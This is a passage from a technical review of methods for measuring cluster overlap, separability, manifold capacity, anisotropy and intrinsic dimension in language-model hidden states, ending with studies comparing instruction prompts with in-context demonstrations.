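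A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) keeps all the distances instead of averaging them. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the distance between the hidden states for inputs $i$ and $j$. The researcher builds a second matrix from the labels and computes the rank correlation between the two matrices. Unlike the silhouette score, which treats all wrong labels alike, this method allows some labels to be more similar than others. When Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked models how many people a photograph showed, they filled the second matrix with the differences between the counts, so a photograph of two people should lie closer to a photograph of three than to a photograph of eight. In the two-group example, the correlation is only about 0.02, because the shared axes make distances vary far more than the label does.

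### Neighbours and density

Another approach looks only at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point, the set $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$. The share of neighbours with the same label is

$$q_k = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} [y_j = y_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Valeriani and colleagues used this measure for protein families. It suits groups of irregular shape, since a group split into two distant pieces can have a poor silhouette although nearly all its neighbours match. For two groups of equal size, the chance level is about 0.5. The example scores only slightly above that, because the nearest points are the ones that happen to agree on the 100 shared axes.

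Neighbourhood overlap has a similar formula but compares two layers, $l$ and $m$, without using labels:

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathcal{N}_k^{l}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{m}(i)\right|$$

The neighbourhood overlap between two layers is 1 if every point has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both, and about $k/(N-1)$ if the two arrangements of the $N$ points are unrelated. With 10,000 prompts and 30 neighbours, the unrelated case gives about 0.003. A low value between adjacent layers means that the model rearranges its representations of the prompts there. A high value means that points keep most of their neighbours, not that groups of points overlap.

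Density-peak clustering, which Rodriguez and Laio introduced in 2014, looks for groups without any labels. In its simplest form, it computes two numbers for each point:

$$\rho_i = \#\{j : d_{ij} < r\}, \qquad \delta_i = \min_{j:\,\rho_j > \rho_i} d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, $\rho_i$ is the number of points within a chosen radius $r$ of point $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to the nearest point with a larger $\rho$. A point where $\rho_i$ and $\delta_i$ are both large is the centre of a cluster. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. Researchers can then compare the clusters with their own labels. In the example, the density has two peaks, but a typical point's nearest neighbour is more than 10 units away, and counting neighbours at that distance cannot reveal a gap about 1 unit wide.

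### Flat boundaries

Two groups are linearly separable if a flat boundary puts them on opposite sides. With labels $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$, this means that some vector $w$ and number $c$ satisfy

$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + c) > 0 \quad \text{for every point } i$$

In the example, the boundary halfway between the groups on the first axis is ten standard deviations from each group's mean, so the chance that any of the 2,000 points falls on the wrong side is negligible. The groups are therefore almost perfectly separable, despite having a silhouette of 0.0025.

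Both results are correct. Every axis contributes to a distance, so 100 irrelevant axes outweigh one relevant axis. A flat boundary can run parallel to the irrelevant axes and so depend only on the relevant one. A linear map inside a transformer can pick out a single direction in the same way, so a low silhouette score is weak evidence that the model has lost a distinction.

Separability can mislead in the opposite direction when there are few points. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, cite a theorem that Cover proved in 1965. Suppose that $P$ points lie in $N$ dimensions, that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, and that a coin toss decides each label. The probability that a flat boundary through the origin separates the labels is

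$$p(N, P) = 2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

This probability is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions, and 1/2 when $P = 2N$. In a plane, random labels are separable with probability 3/4 for three points and 1/2 for four. In high dimensions, the probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 close to $P = 2N$.

Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte's study has 1,920 stories, far fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B's hidden states. If the stories' hidden states are linearly independent, a flat boundary can separate any division of the stories into two groups, even a random one. Perfectly separating the points used to find the boundary is therefore no evidence that the model represents the label. The usual safeguard is to test the boundary on new points, where random labels would give an accuracy of about 50%. The two-group example has 2,000 points in only 101 dimensions, so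 a flat boundary could almost never separate random labels.

### Manifold capacity

Linear separability is a yes-or-no property, and manifold capacity grades it by measuring how few dimensions are enough to separate the classes. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) extends results about single points to whole category manifolds. Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied this theory to image networks in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020). Kirsanov and colleagues use capacity to compare instructions with demonstrations, and describe it as the "number of linearly decodable classes per dimension".

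To measure it directly, a researcher projects $P$ category manifolds onto a random subspace of $n$ dimensions, gives each manifold a random label of $+1$ or $-1$, and checks whether a flat boundary through the origin separates the two sides. Repeating this many times gives the success rate $p_n$. The capacity is the number of manifolds divided by the smallest dimension at which separation succeeds at least half the time:

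$$\alpha = \frac{P}{n^*}, \qquad n^* = \min\{n : p_n \ge 0.5\}$$

If eight emotions remain separable down to 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.4. For a large number of single points, Cover's theorem gives a capacity of 2. Manifolds with many points usually have a lower capacity, because the boundary must keep all of a manifold's points on the same side.

Chou and colleagues give an approximate formula in terms of a manifold's radius $R$ and dimension $D$:

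$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

The radius is the manifold's spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and the dimension is the number of directions in which it spreads. With $R = 1$ and $D = 4$, the capacity is 0.5. Halving the radius raises it to 1.25, while doubling the dimension lowers it to 0.25. As the radius grows, the capacity approaches $1/D$, because the boundary has to run almost parallel to all $D$ directions. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* adds that capacity changes from high to low at a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. A manifold with four times as many dimensions must therefore have about half the radius to keep a high capacity.

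The $R$ and $D$ in this formula describe only the anchor points, which determine where the boundary lies for a given projection and labelling, so they differ from the ordinary radius and dimension of the cloud. With the ordinary radius, the formula would give unlimited capacity for a manifold that shrinks to a point, whereas the true limit for many unrelated manifolds is 2. Kirsanov and colleagues instead report the largest distance between any two points as the radius and the participation ratio as the dimension. These are easier to interpret, but they do not determine the capacity.

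Capacity also depends on how the manifolds are positioned and oriented relative to one another. In Chou and colleagues' simulations, two clouds with $D = 4$ and $R = 1$ had a lower capacity when their centres lay in similar directions from the origin, since a boundary through the origin then had less room to pass between them. Capacity was higher when the clouds varied along the same axes. Alignment between the centre of one manifold and the axes of another has a less regular effect. Earlier formulas assumed randomly oriented manifolds, and *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) extended the theory to manifolds with correlated centres and axes.

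In the two-group example, capacity is higher when the groups share axes. If the two groups always have opposite labels, they remain separable only in random projections that keep more than 90 of the 101 dimensions, which gives a capacity of about 0.02. If each group varied along 100 axes of its own, the boundary would have to avoid about 200 directions, and the capacity would fall to about 0.01. Both values are very low even though the groups are almost perfectly separable in the full space. Capacity is high only when the distinction is large enough to remain after most directions are removed, so it agrees with the silhouette here.

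Capacity also depends on sample size. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021), the effective dimension of a manifold made of sampled points should generally grow with the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 30 stories per label to 240 would then raise the dimension by about 60%, even if the model stayed the same. Researchers should therefore compare capacities only between clouds with the same number of points per label.

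### Anisotropy

Capacity and cosine similarity both depend on where the origin lies. Hidden states often lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Its usual measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen hidden states, which would be 0 if their directions were evenly distributed.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found anisotropy in nearly all layers of three early language models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 looks high. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words before interpreting any similarity.

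Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other 767 averaged near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate contributes about 32,400 to the squared length of a hidden state and the others together contribute about 455, so any two hidden states have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99.

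The rogue dimensions also determined which pairs looked more similar than others. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate in that layer, the remaining coordinates explained only 3% of the variance in the original similarities. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. Yet the coordinates that dominated the similarities were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions when set to zero. They recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

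Centring is the first half of this procedure. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) uses a simple model that shows what it removes. Each hidden state is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an individual part:

$$h_i = \mu + \sigma\epsilon_i$$

If $\mu$ is long, all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, whatever their individual parts contain. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Centring, like any shift of the whole cloud, leaves the silhouette score unchanged.

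The same model reveals a problem with averages over tokens. Averaging cancels the individual parts but preserves $\mu$, so the averages for two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens have a similarity of about

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + c/m)(1 + c/n)}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

where $d$ is the ambient dimension. With $c = 1$, two single tokens have a similarity of 0.5, two averages over 10 tokens have 0.91, and two averages over 100 tokens have 0.99. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which they are not in real text, but it shows why longer prompts can look more alike for no reason connected with their meaning.

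Recent models can be just as anisotropic as the early ones. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models trained on program code, the average similarity of random pairs was high even in the least anisotropic layer, at 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. The researchers therefore centred the hidden states before comparing them. Even then, the similarity between code and English in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder closely followed the length of the code, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 and 0.96. But Schulte and Rügamer found much lower averages in Llama and Mistral, so researchers have to measure anisotropy for each model and type of cloud.

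*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that anisotropy may be inherent to self-attention and may reflect a reduction in dimension that helps a model generalise, so it is not necessarily a defect. Hidden states that all lie in a narrow cone can still have structure within it. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* identifies isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds among such states.

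Centring can also remove what a researcher wants to study. If one cloud comes from prompts with an instruction and another from the same prompts without it, centring each cloud on its own mean removes the average difference between them, which Stolfo and colleagues used as a steering vector. Subtracting one common mean from both clouds preserves this difference.

### Two-dimensional plots

Plots of hidden states are often the first evidence a reader sees for or against overlap. In the two-group example, a plot of the first two principal components would capture about 2% of the total variance and show a single round cloud with the two labels thoroughly mixed. The axis that separates the groups is the last of the 101 principal components, because its variance is only about 0.25, while each shared axis has a variance of 1.

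In a linear projection such as this one, groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space. If a straight line separates two groups in the plot, however, a flat boundary separates the same points in the full space. The gap may still be an accident if the researcher used the labels to choose the projection. With fewer points than dimensions, a suitable projection can produce a clean gap even between randomly labelled groups.

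Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP offer no such guarantee. They are designed to keep near neighbours together but can stretch or compress the rest of the cloud, so the width of a gap and the size of a cluster have no fixed meaning. With some settings, they can also split a continuous cloud into separate clusters. Multidimensional scaling, which Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte use for their plots, preserves all the distances as closely as possible, but a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve them when many points are about equally far apart, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. Researchers can use such plots to spot patterns, then test those patterns with a measure computed in the full space.

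### Capacity while a model reasons

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tracked capacity as models wrote out their reasoning. The main task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))". The full-size version had 256 expressions with 31 operations each. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave the correct final answer 99% of the time when it worked through the operations in order, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

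The researchers prescribed a fixed layout, which let them compare hidden states at the same stage of every solution. At each stage, they divided the 256 hidden states by whether the correct result of one particular operation was true or false, and computed

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}, \qquad N^* = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\|\Pi_V(t)\|^2\right]$$

Here $V$ is the cone of all sums of the vectors $y_i x_i$ with non-negative weights, $t$ is a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates, and $\Pi_V(t)$ is the point of $V$ closest to $t$. If all the $y_i x_i$ point in similar directions, the cone is narrow, $N^*$ is small and capacity is high. This calculation replaces the repeated random projections and requires no classifier training, but sample size still affects the result. By Cover's theorem, random labels for 256 points are separable half the time in 128 dimensions, so the chance level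 is about 2/128, or 0.016.

In layer 20, the capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote the operation's result, then fell rapidly. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation required that result. Linear probe accuracy also peaked just before the model wrote the result, but it stayed above 90% during the next two operations, when capacity was almost at chance level.

The second rise could have occurred because the model was about to write the earlier result again. To test this, the researchers told the model to leave earlier results out of its working and, in a stronger version of the test, to replace the whole line of working with asterisks. The capacity for the earlier results still rose. The same pattern appeared when the model judged whether applicants described in a short paragraph met a list of criteria. It also appeared in three other open models with 7 to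 20 billion parameters, although some of these made many more mistakes.

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. They suggest that the model moves old results out of the directions it uses for current work. The two-group example allows a simpler explanation. Capacity falls whenever other variation grows large relative to the difference between the labels, even if a flat boundary still separates the groups perfectly. Hidden states at later tokens carry information about the next operation, which could add enough variation to lower capacity without any special mechanism for clearing away old results. The timing of the peaks links capacity to computation, but the study does not test whether changing capacity directly makes the answers worse.

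## How clusters alter the intrinsic-dimension estimate

Intrinsic dimension (ID) and cluster overlap are not independent measurements. An ID estimator does not use labels, but when points form tight groups, the groups determine which points are neighbours, so the estimate can depend on how many points the researcher happened to sample from each group.

A comparison between parts of speech shows how much this matters. Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (2026), in *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, reported that in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, nouns and other open-class words (classes that readily gain new members) have higher-dimensional representations than short function words. Osman and colleagues first compared nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They applied GRIDE, which compares each point's distances to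 two of its neighbours, to 10,000 last-token states per class at a scale of $k = 128$. Nouns again had the higher estimate at nearly every layer, perhaps because their meanings are more varied. But when the researchers matched the two classes, with 25 different words in each, 400 samples per word and similar word frequencies, prepositions had the higher estimate.

The unmatched samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions, so each noun appeared about 4 times on average and each preposition about 233 times. The 128th neighbour of a typical preposition could therefore be the same preposition in another sentence, but that of a typical noun had to be a different noun.

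### Counting neighbours

To study vocabulary on its own, Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each, ranging from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 different nouns. Each sample contains three Wikipedia sentences and the start of a fourth, which stops at the chosen noun. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer for $k$ = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and repeated this with four independent draws of samples.

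With $N$ samples spread evenly over $n$ nouns, there are $m = N/n$ samples per noun, so each sample has at most $m-1$ others with the same noun. GRIDE uses the distances to the $(k/2)$-th and $k$-th neighbours, which leaves three cases:

$$\begin{aligned}
k < m: &\quad \text{both neighbours can have the same noun (local)}\\
k/2 < m \le k: &\quad \text{only the nearer one can (mixed)}\\
m \le k/2: &\quad \text{neither can (global)}
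\end{aligned}$$

A local estimate describes how the hidden state for one word varies with its context. A global estimate describes how the model arranges different words relative to one another. The transition between them begins at $k = m$, which means at

$$n_{\text{transition}} = \frac{N}{k}$$

different nouns, and it ends at twice that number. Applied to six of the eleven datasets, the rule gives:

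| Different nouns | Samples per noun | $k = 16$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ | $k = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | local | local | local | mixed |
| 50 | 200 | local | local | local | global |
| 100 | 100 | local | local | mixed | global |
| 250 | 40 | local | mixed | global | global |
| 1,000 | 10 | mixed | global | global | global |
| 10,000 | 1 | global | global | global | global |

The global case follows from arithmetic alone, because a sample cannot have more same-word neighbours than there are other samples of that word. The local case also depends on how the model arranges the samples. When $k < m$, there are enough samples of the same word to fill a neighbourhood, but they fill it only if the samples of each word lie closer to one another than to samples of other words.

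An invented example shows why the three cases give different numbers. For large $k$, GRIDE's estimate is roughly $\log 2/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the ratio of the distances to two neighbours. If a typical point's two neighbours are both in its own word group, at distances of 10 and 10.7, the estimate is about 10. If the nearer neighbour stays at 10 but the farther one belongs to another word, at 15, the estimate drops to 1.7. If both belong to other words, at 15 and 15.6, it rises to about 18. The mixed value of 1.7 mostly reflects the gap between groups and is a poor measure of the number of directions in either the groups or the whole cloud.

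### What the estimates did

At every scale, the datasets with few nouns had low intrinsic-dimension estimates throughout Qwen3-8B, and those with many nouns had high ones. Only the dataset that the rule classifies as mixed fell between the two groups. Its estimate started low in the early layers and joined the high group by the last layer.

The effect of vocabulary also changed direction. In the local regime, fewer nouns gave a higher ID, while in the global regime, more nouns did, with diminishing returns. Osman and colleagues explain the levelling off with the smallest possible share of neighbours that have a different noun:

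$$\rho_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{m-1}{k}\right)$$

At $k = 512$, this share is 99.4% with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, so doubling the vocabulary barely changes the neighbourhoods. The ID profiles for these two datasets were almost identical.

For the local regime, they conjecture that more samples of a word reveal more of its variation across contexts. The estimator's downward bias in high dimensions may also contribute, because it worsens as the neighbourhood grows. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) demonstrated this with GRIDE on 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes, without clusters. Reducing the number of samples per word would have a similar effect within each word's group, because the same $k$ neighbours would make up a larger part of the group.

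The transition rule predicts that where the change occurs depends only on the ratio $k/m$. When Osman and colleagues plotted the ID against this ratio, without fitting any parameters, the curves for all six scales coincided at layers 5, 21 and 30, and somewhat less closely at layer 36, the last layer. The transition also appeared at the predicted point with the MLE instead of GRIDE, with a mixture of word classes instead of nouns alone, and in seven other open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. All the text came from English Wikipedia, so other languages and genres remain untested.

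The rule also applies to the reversal between nouns and prepositions. After matching, both classes had 400 samples per word at $k = 128$, so both estimates are in the local regime and measure variation around a single word. It is plausible that a preposition varies in more directions than a noun, because a word like "of" has little content of its own and depends heavily on what surrounds it. But the result does not show that prepositions differ from one another in more ways than nouns do. With 25 words and 10,000 samples, a global comparison would need $k$ to be at least 800.

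The layer profiles peaked in the middle layers in both regimes, so vocabulary alone does not produce that peak. This does not address Schulte and Rügamer's objection based on Lipschitz layers. In the mixed regime, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the transition. Baroni and colleagues found late peaks in three of six models on ordinary passages, whose last words vary freely. Those peaks could have a similar cause, and counting how often neighbours share a last word would help to check this.

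### Whether the groups hold together

Osman and colleagues tested the clustering assumption by taking the nearest $m-1$ neighbours of each point and computing the share with the same noun. The test is demanding because the share reaches 1 only if every point is closer to all the other samples of its noun than to any sample of a different noun. In the early and middle layers, the share stayed close to 1 in all the datasets. In the last layers it fell, most of all in datasets with many nouns, to between 0.2 and 0.4.

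Even 0.2 is far above chance, which is about $1/n$, or 0.001 for 1,000 nouns. But at that level, most of a point's neighbours belong to other words, so the estimate no longer describes variation around one word, even though $k$ is below $m$. Osman and colleagues do not fully explain the decline. One likely reason is that the last layers prepare the next token. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, describe the final layer of such models as encoding the upcoming token rather than the current one. Two sentences that end in different nouns may both continue with "of", which would bring their hidden states closer together.

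### A small cluster that raises the estimate

Even a small cluster can also distort the estimate. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found this in the embedding tables of several models. Most embeddings have a length close to some value $\rho$, but some are much shorter and lie near the origin. In high dimensions, two ordinary embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about $1.41\rho$ apart, while each is only about $\rho$ from the short ones. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore often both short embeddings at nearly the same distance, which makes the estimate very high.

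Earlier work had found that the dimension of Pythia's embeddings grows with the size of the model. In Quemy's reproduction, MLE estimates at $k = 5$ rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings brought all the estimates down to between 10 and 17 and eliminated the growth. In eleven models, removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly. In two models, putting back a quarter of the short embeddings that had been removed restored the entire effect.

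This changes the interpretation of Robinson and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where the median local dimension at the smaller radius was 389. Quemy ran their method on 4,000 tokens and got a median of 507 with the short embeddings and 41 without them. At the larger radius, where the short embeddings have less influence, removing them hardly changed the median. The evidence against a manifold did not depend on them either, since the test rejected a manifold at three tokens with them and at two without them. Quemy studied only embeddings, so whether similar groups exist among hidden states in later layers remains an open question.

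### Prompts built from templates

Studies of instructions often produce many prompts by filling a few templates with different content. The same counting then applies to templates instead of nouns. As an illustration, suppose that a researcher fills each of 50 instruction templates with 200 texts, for a total of 10,000 prompts. Then $m = 200$, and the scale determines what the ID estimate describes:

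| Scale | Neighbours used | Regime | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 64$ | 32nd and 64th | local | How hidden states vary with the text under one instruction |
| $k = 256$ | 128th and 256th | mixed | Partly the gap between templates |
| $k = 512$ | 256th and 512th | global | How prompts from different templates are arranged |

This holds only if prompts that share a template cluster together, which is plausible but not certain. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as separators and capitalization without changing the meaning of a prompt. They found that the more separable the formats were in a model's internal representations, the more its accuracy varied between them. But separable groups need not be clusters, as the example with a silhouette of 0.0025 showed. *Finding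 Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by the model components involved in processing them, such as attention heads, rather than by hidden states. The groups mostly followed templates, but models differed in which aspect of the template mattered, and Gemma seemed to respond to finer details of the prompts. If hidden states behave similarly, the number of prompts per template may not be the right $m$ for every model.

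Chat formats remove one source of clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, many formats end the prompt with tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Some formats don't, but the one for Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, closes the user's message with a fixed marker. Either way, every prompt ends in the same token, so for 10,000 prompts $m$ is 10,000. The final word no longer separates the prompts into groups, but templates still can, and perhaps topics or languages can too. Osman and colleagues suggest that texts from a specialised field might form a tighter cluster than general texts, which would be harder to predict by counting.

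It is easy to repeat the mistake with nouns and prepositions when comparing system prompts with user requests. If one cloud contains 10,000 system prompts from 20 templates and another contains 10,000 user requests that people wrote separately, $m$ is 500 in the first and about 1 in the second. At $k = 64$, the first estimate is local and the second is global, so a higher ID for the requests would not show that the model represents them more richly.

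### Checks for a study of instructions

The most direct remedy is to match the groups, with the same number of templates in each condition, the same number of prompts per template and, where possible, the same content. The nested and unnested sentences of Baroni and colleagues are nearly matched in this way, because both versions end in the same verbs. With 10,000 sentences and at most 65 final verbs, each verb appears at least about 150 times on average, and TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. If sentences cluster by final verb, both estimates are local, and the higher ID of the nested sentences means the hidden state at a given verb varies in more directions. In their sentences with ambiguous structure, the final words varied from pair to pair, so they interpreted only the difference between the two versions, not the overall shape of the profile.

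Discarding prompts to equalise the groups also moves the estimate to a coarser scale, an effect Facco and colleagues used when they thinned out their data. Both conditions should therefore have the same total number of prompts and the same number per template.

Estimating the dimension at several scales shows whether a conclusion depends on the regime. Emily Cheng and colleagues did this for each model, collection of text and layer. Estimates fall as $k$ grows even for evenly spread points in high dimensions, so a change with $k$ does not by itself reveal clusters. A better test keeps $k$ and the total number of prompts fixed and varies the number of prompts per template. If clusters are responsible, the estimate should shift where the number per template passes $k$.

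Researchers should also report the number of prompts in each group, not just the average, because points can fall in different regimes when group sizes differ. Suppose half the prompts come from one large template and have a local estimate of 10, while the other half are all different and have a global estimate of 40. Averaging the inverses, as TwoNN and the MLE do, gives 16, which describes neither half. Measuring the share of neighbours from the same template at each layer would show whether the groups stay clustered.

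Without such counts, some results are hard to interpret. Vallisa and colleagues estimated the dimension around each token within single documents, using neighbours from all parts of speech. The estimates for function words peaked and fell in earlier layers than those for content words. A simple classifier using a token's estimated dimensions across the layers of four models could tell the two classes apart with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% when the researchers shuffled the features. But "the" may occur dozens of times in a document where most nouns occur only a few times, so the classifier might be detecting repetition rather than grammar. Vocabulary also affects measures of category manifolds. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) found that the more distinct words a grammatical category contained, the less its manifold's radius and dimension tended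 to grow across layers.

A researcher can also choose in advance whether the estimate is local or global. Taking one prompt from each of many templates makes it global at every scale, while estimating the ID separately within each template keeps it local. If the cloud is a union of manifolds, one for each instruction, the separate estimates can also show whether those manifolds differ in dimension, which a single estimate for the whole cloud would not show.

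## Instructions compared with worked examples

A prompt can describe a task or demonstrate it with examples. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt" should lead a model to "Cairo", and so should a list of other countries with their capitals followed by "Egypt". When a model picks up the task from examples without any change to its weights, researchers call it in-context learning. Quite different arrangements of hidden states could produce the same answer, so researchers have compared the clouds of hidden states that the two kinds of prompt produce.

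### One sentence, three prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues made this comparison in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write sentences with three independent labels for sentiment, topic and intent, each with five options. For example, a sentence about an ancient printer that suddenly starts spewing out binary code has the labels surprise, technology and humorous. The demonstrations came from one set of 500 sentences and the test sentences from another, with 100 test sentences per category.

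The instruction prompt describes a classification task and lists the five categories before the sentence to be classified. The demonstration prompt instead puts 1 to 40 labelled sentences before it, without describing the task. A control prompt has nothing before the sentence. All three prompts end in "Category:", so the last token starts with the same embedding in each.

At every layer, they computed manifold capacity (the number of linearly separable categories per dimension) for the last tokens and for averages over the test sentence's own tokens. Every condition uses the same test sentences, so differences in sample size cannot affect the comparison.

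### Effects on the sentence and on the last token

Demonstrations raised the capacity of the sentence averages in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of Llama's 32. The cloud for each category spread in fewer directions, and the clouds were better positioned relative to one another. The instruction left the sentence averages much as they were in the control prompt. It also comes before the sentence, so the architecture would have allowed it to change them.

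The labels in the demonstrations hardly affected the sentence averages. Capacity was about the same whether Kirsanov and colleagues used the correct category names, replaced them with arbitrary letters, or swapped them consistently, so that joyful sentences might have the label "Anger". The sentence averages therefore seem to depend on the example sentences rather than their labels. The study has no control with unrelated text of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes merely from a longer prompt.

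At the last token, the instruction raised capacity above the control from about layer 8 through the final layer, and even a couple of demonstrations raised it further. Letter labels gave a much lower capacity than category names, but swapped category names gave about the same capacity as correct ones.

### Better separation with worse answers

With five or fewer demonstrations, the model separated the sentiments better at the last token than with the instruction, but answered less accurately. Demonstrations led to higher accuracy than the instruction only when there were more than five. Capacity was as high with swapped names as with correct ones, but accuracy was low whether the researchers scored the answers against the swapped names or the original ones.

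The choice of demonstrations had a similar effect. Across random sets of five, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Capacity varied across layers in almost the same way for the five worst sets as for the five best, and even the worst had a higher capacity than the instruction. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain the distinction but the readout does not use it.

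Part of this failure may be due to missing category names, since the instruction lists all five but two demonstrations can show at most two. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right name had the highest score in the whole vocabulary. A model could therefore separate all five groups perfectly and still be unlikely to answer "Surprise" if no demonstration used that name. Missing names cannot explain the poor results with some sets of five demonstrations, because the researchers spread demonstrations as evenly as possible over the categories, so all five names appeared. Always giving the same category would achieve an accuracy of 0.2, so in the worst runs, which scored lower, the model must have often answered with other words or matched sentences to the wrong names.

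### Two ways for the readout to fail

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, give a mathematical account of the gap. Suppose that there are two labels, A and B, and that the readout gives them the scores $E_A \cdot h$ and $E_B \cdot h$ for a hidden state $h$. For any direction $u$, let $S(u)$ be the share of hidden states on the correct side of the flat boundary through the origin that is perpendicular to $u$. Let $S^*$ be the highest share that any direction achieves. Then

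$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; S(u_{AB}) \;\le\; S^*, \qquad u_{AB} = \frac{E_A - E_B}{\|E_A - E_B\|}$$

The first inequality holds because the model can answer A only if A's score is higher than B's, which puts $h$ on A's side of the boundary. The second follows from the definition of $S^*$. Accuracy falls below $S(u_{AB})$ when some third word outscores both labels. $S(u_{AB})$ falls below $S^*$ when the readout compares the labels along a direction that does not separate the groups well.

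An invented example with two coordinates shows the second problem. On the first coordinate, group A has mean 1 and group B has mean −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. On the second, both groups have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A boundary perpendicular to the first axis separates them almost perfectly. But if $E_A - E_B$ points along (0.1, 1), the choice between the labels depends almost entirely on the second coordinate and is correct only about 51% of the time. The clusters are separate in the full space but overlap when projected onto the output direction.

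Finding $S^*$ exactly would mean checking every direction, so Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the hidden states and used its accuracy on the others to measure separability. They studied seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets. Several of the models were much larger than usual in this field.

In Llama-2-70B, adding eight demonstrations to the query raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points but changed separability only slightly. With demonstrations, separability rose in the early layers, and when it levelled off, the hidden states began to align with the difference between the label vectors. This alignment was much weaker without demonstrations. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations hardly changed separability but kept improving alignment. Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" weakened the later rise in alignment and lowered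 accuracy.

They also switched off particular attention heads. An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. At the colon after "Answer", for example, it attends to the answers that followed the earlier colons. Switching off the 10% of heads that behaved most like induction heads cut accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Switching off the same number of heads that attend to the preceding token reduced separability and cut accuracy to 33.1%. Switching off random heads had almost no effect.

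An accuracy of 2.5% is far below chance, because most of the datasets have only two or three labels. Without induction heads, the model must usually have answered with a word that was not a label. Much of the benefit of demonstrations may therefore come from showing the permitted answers, which an instruction can state directly.

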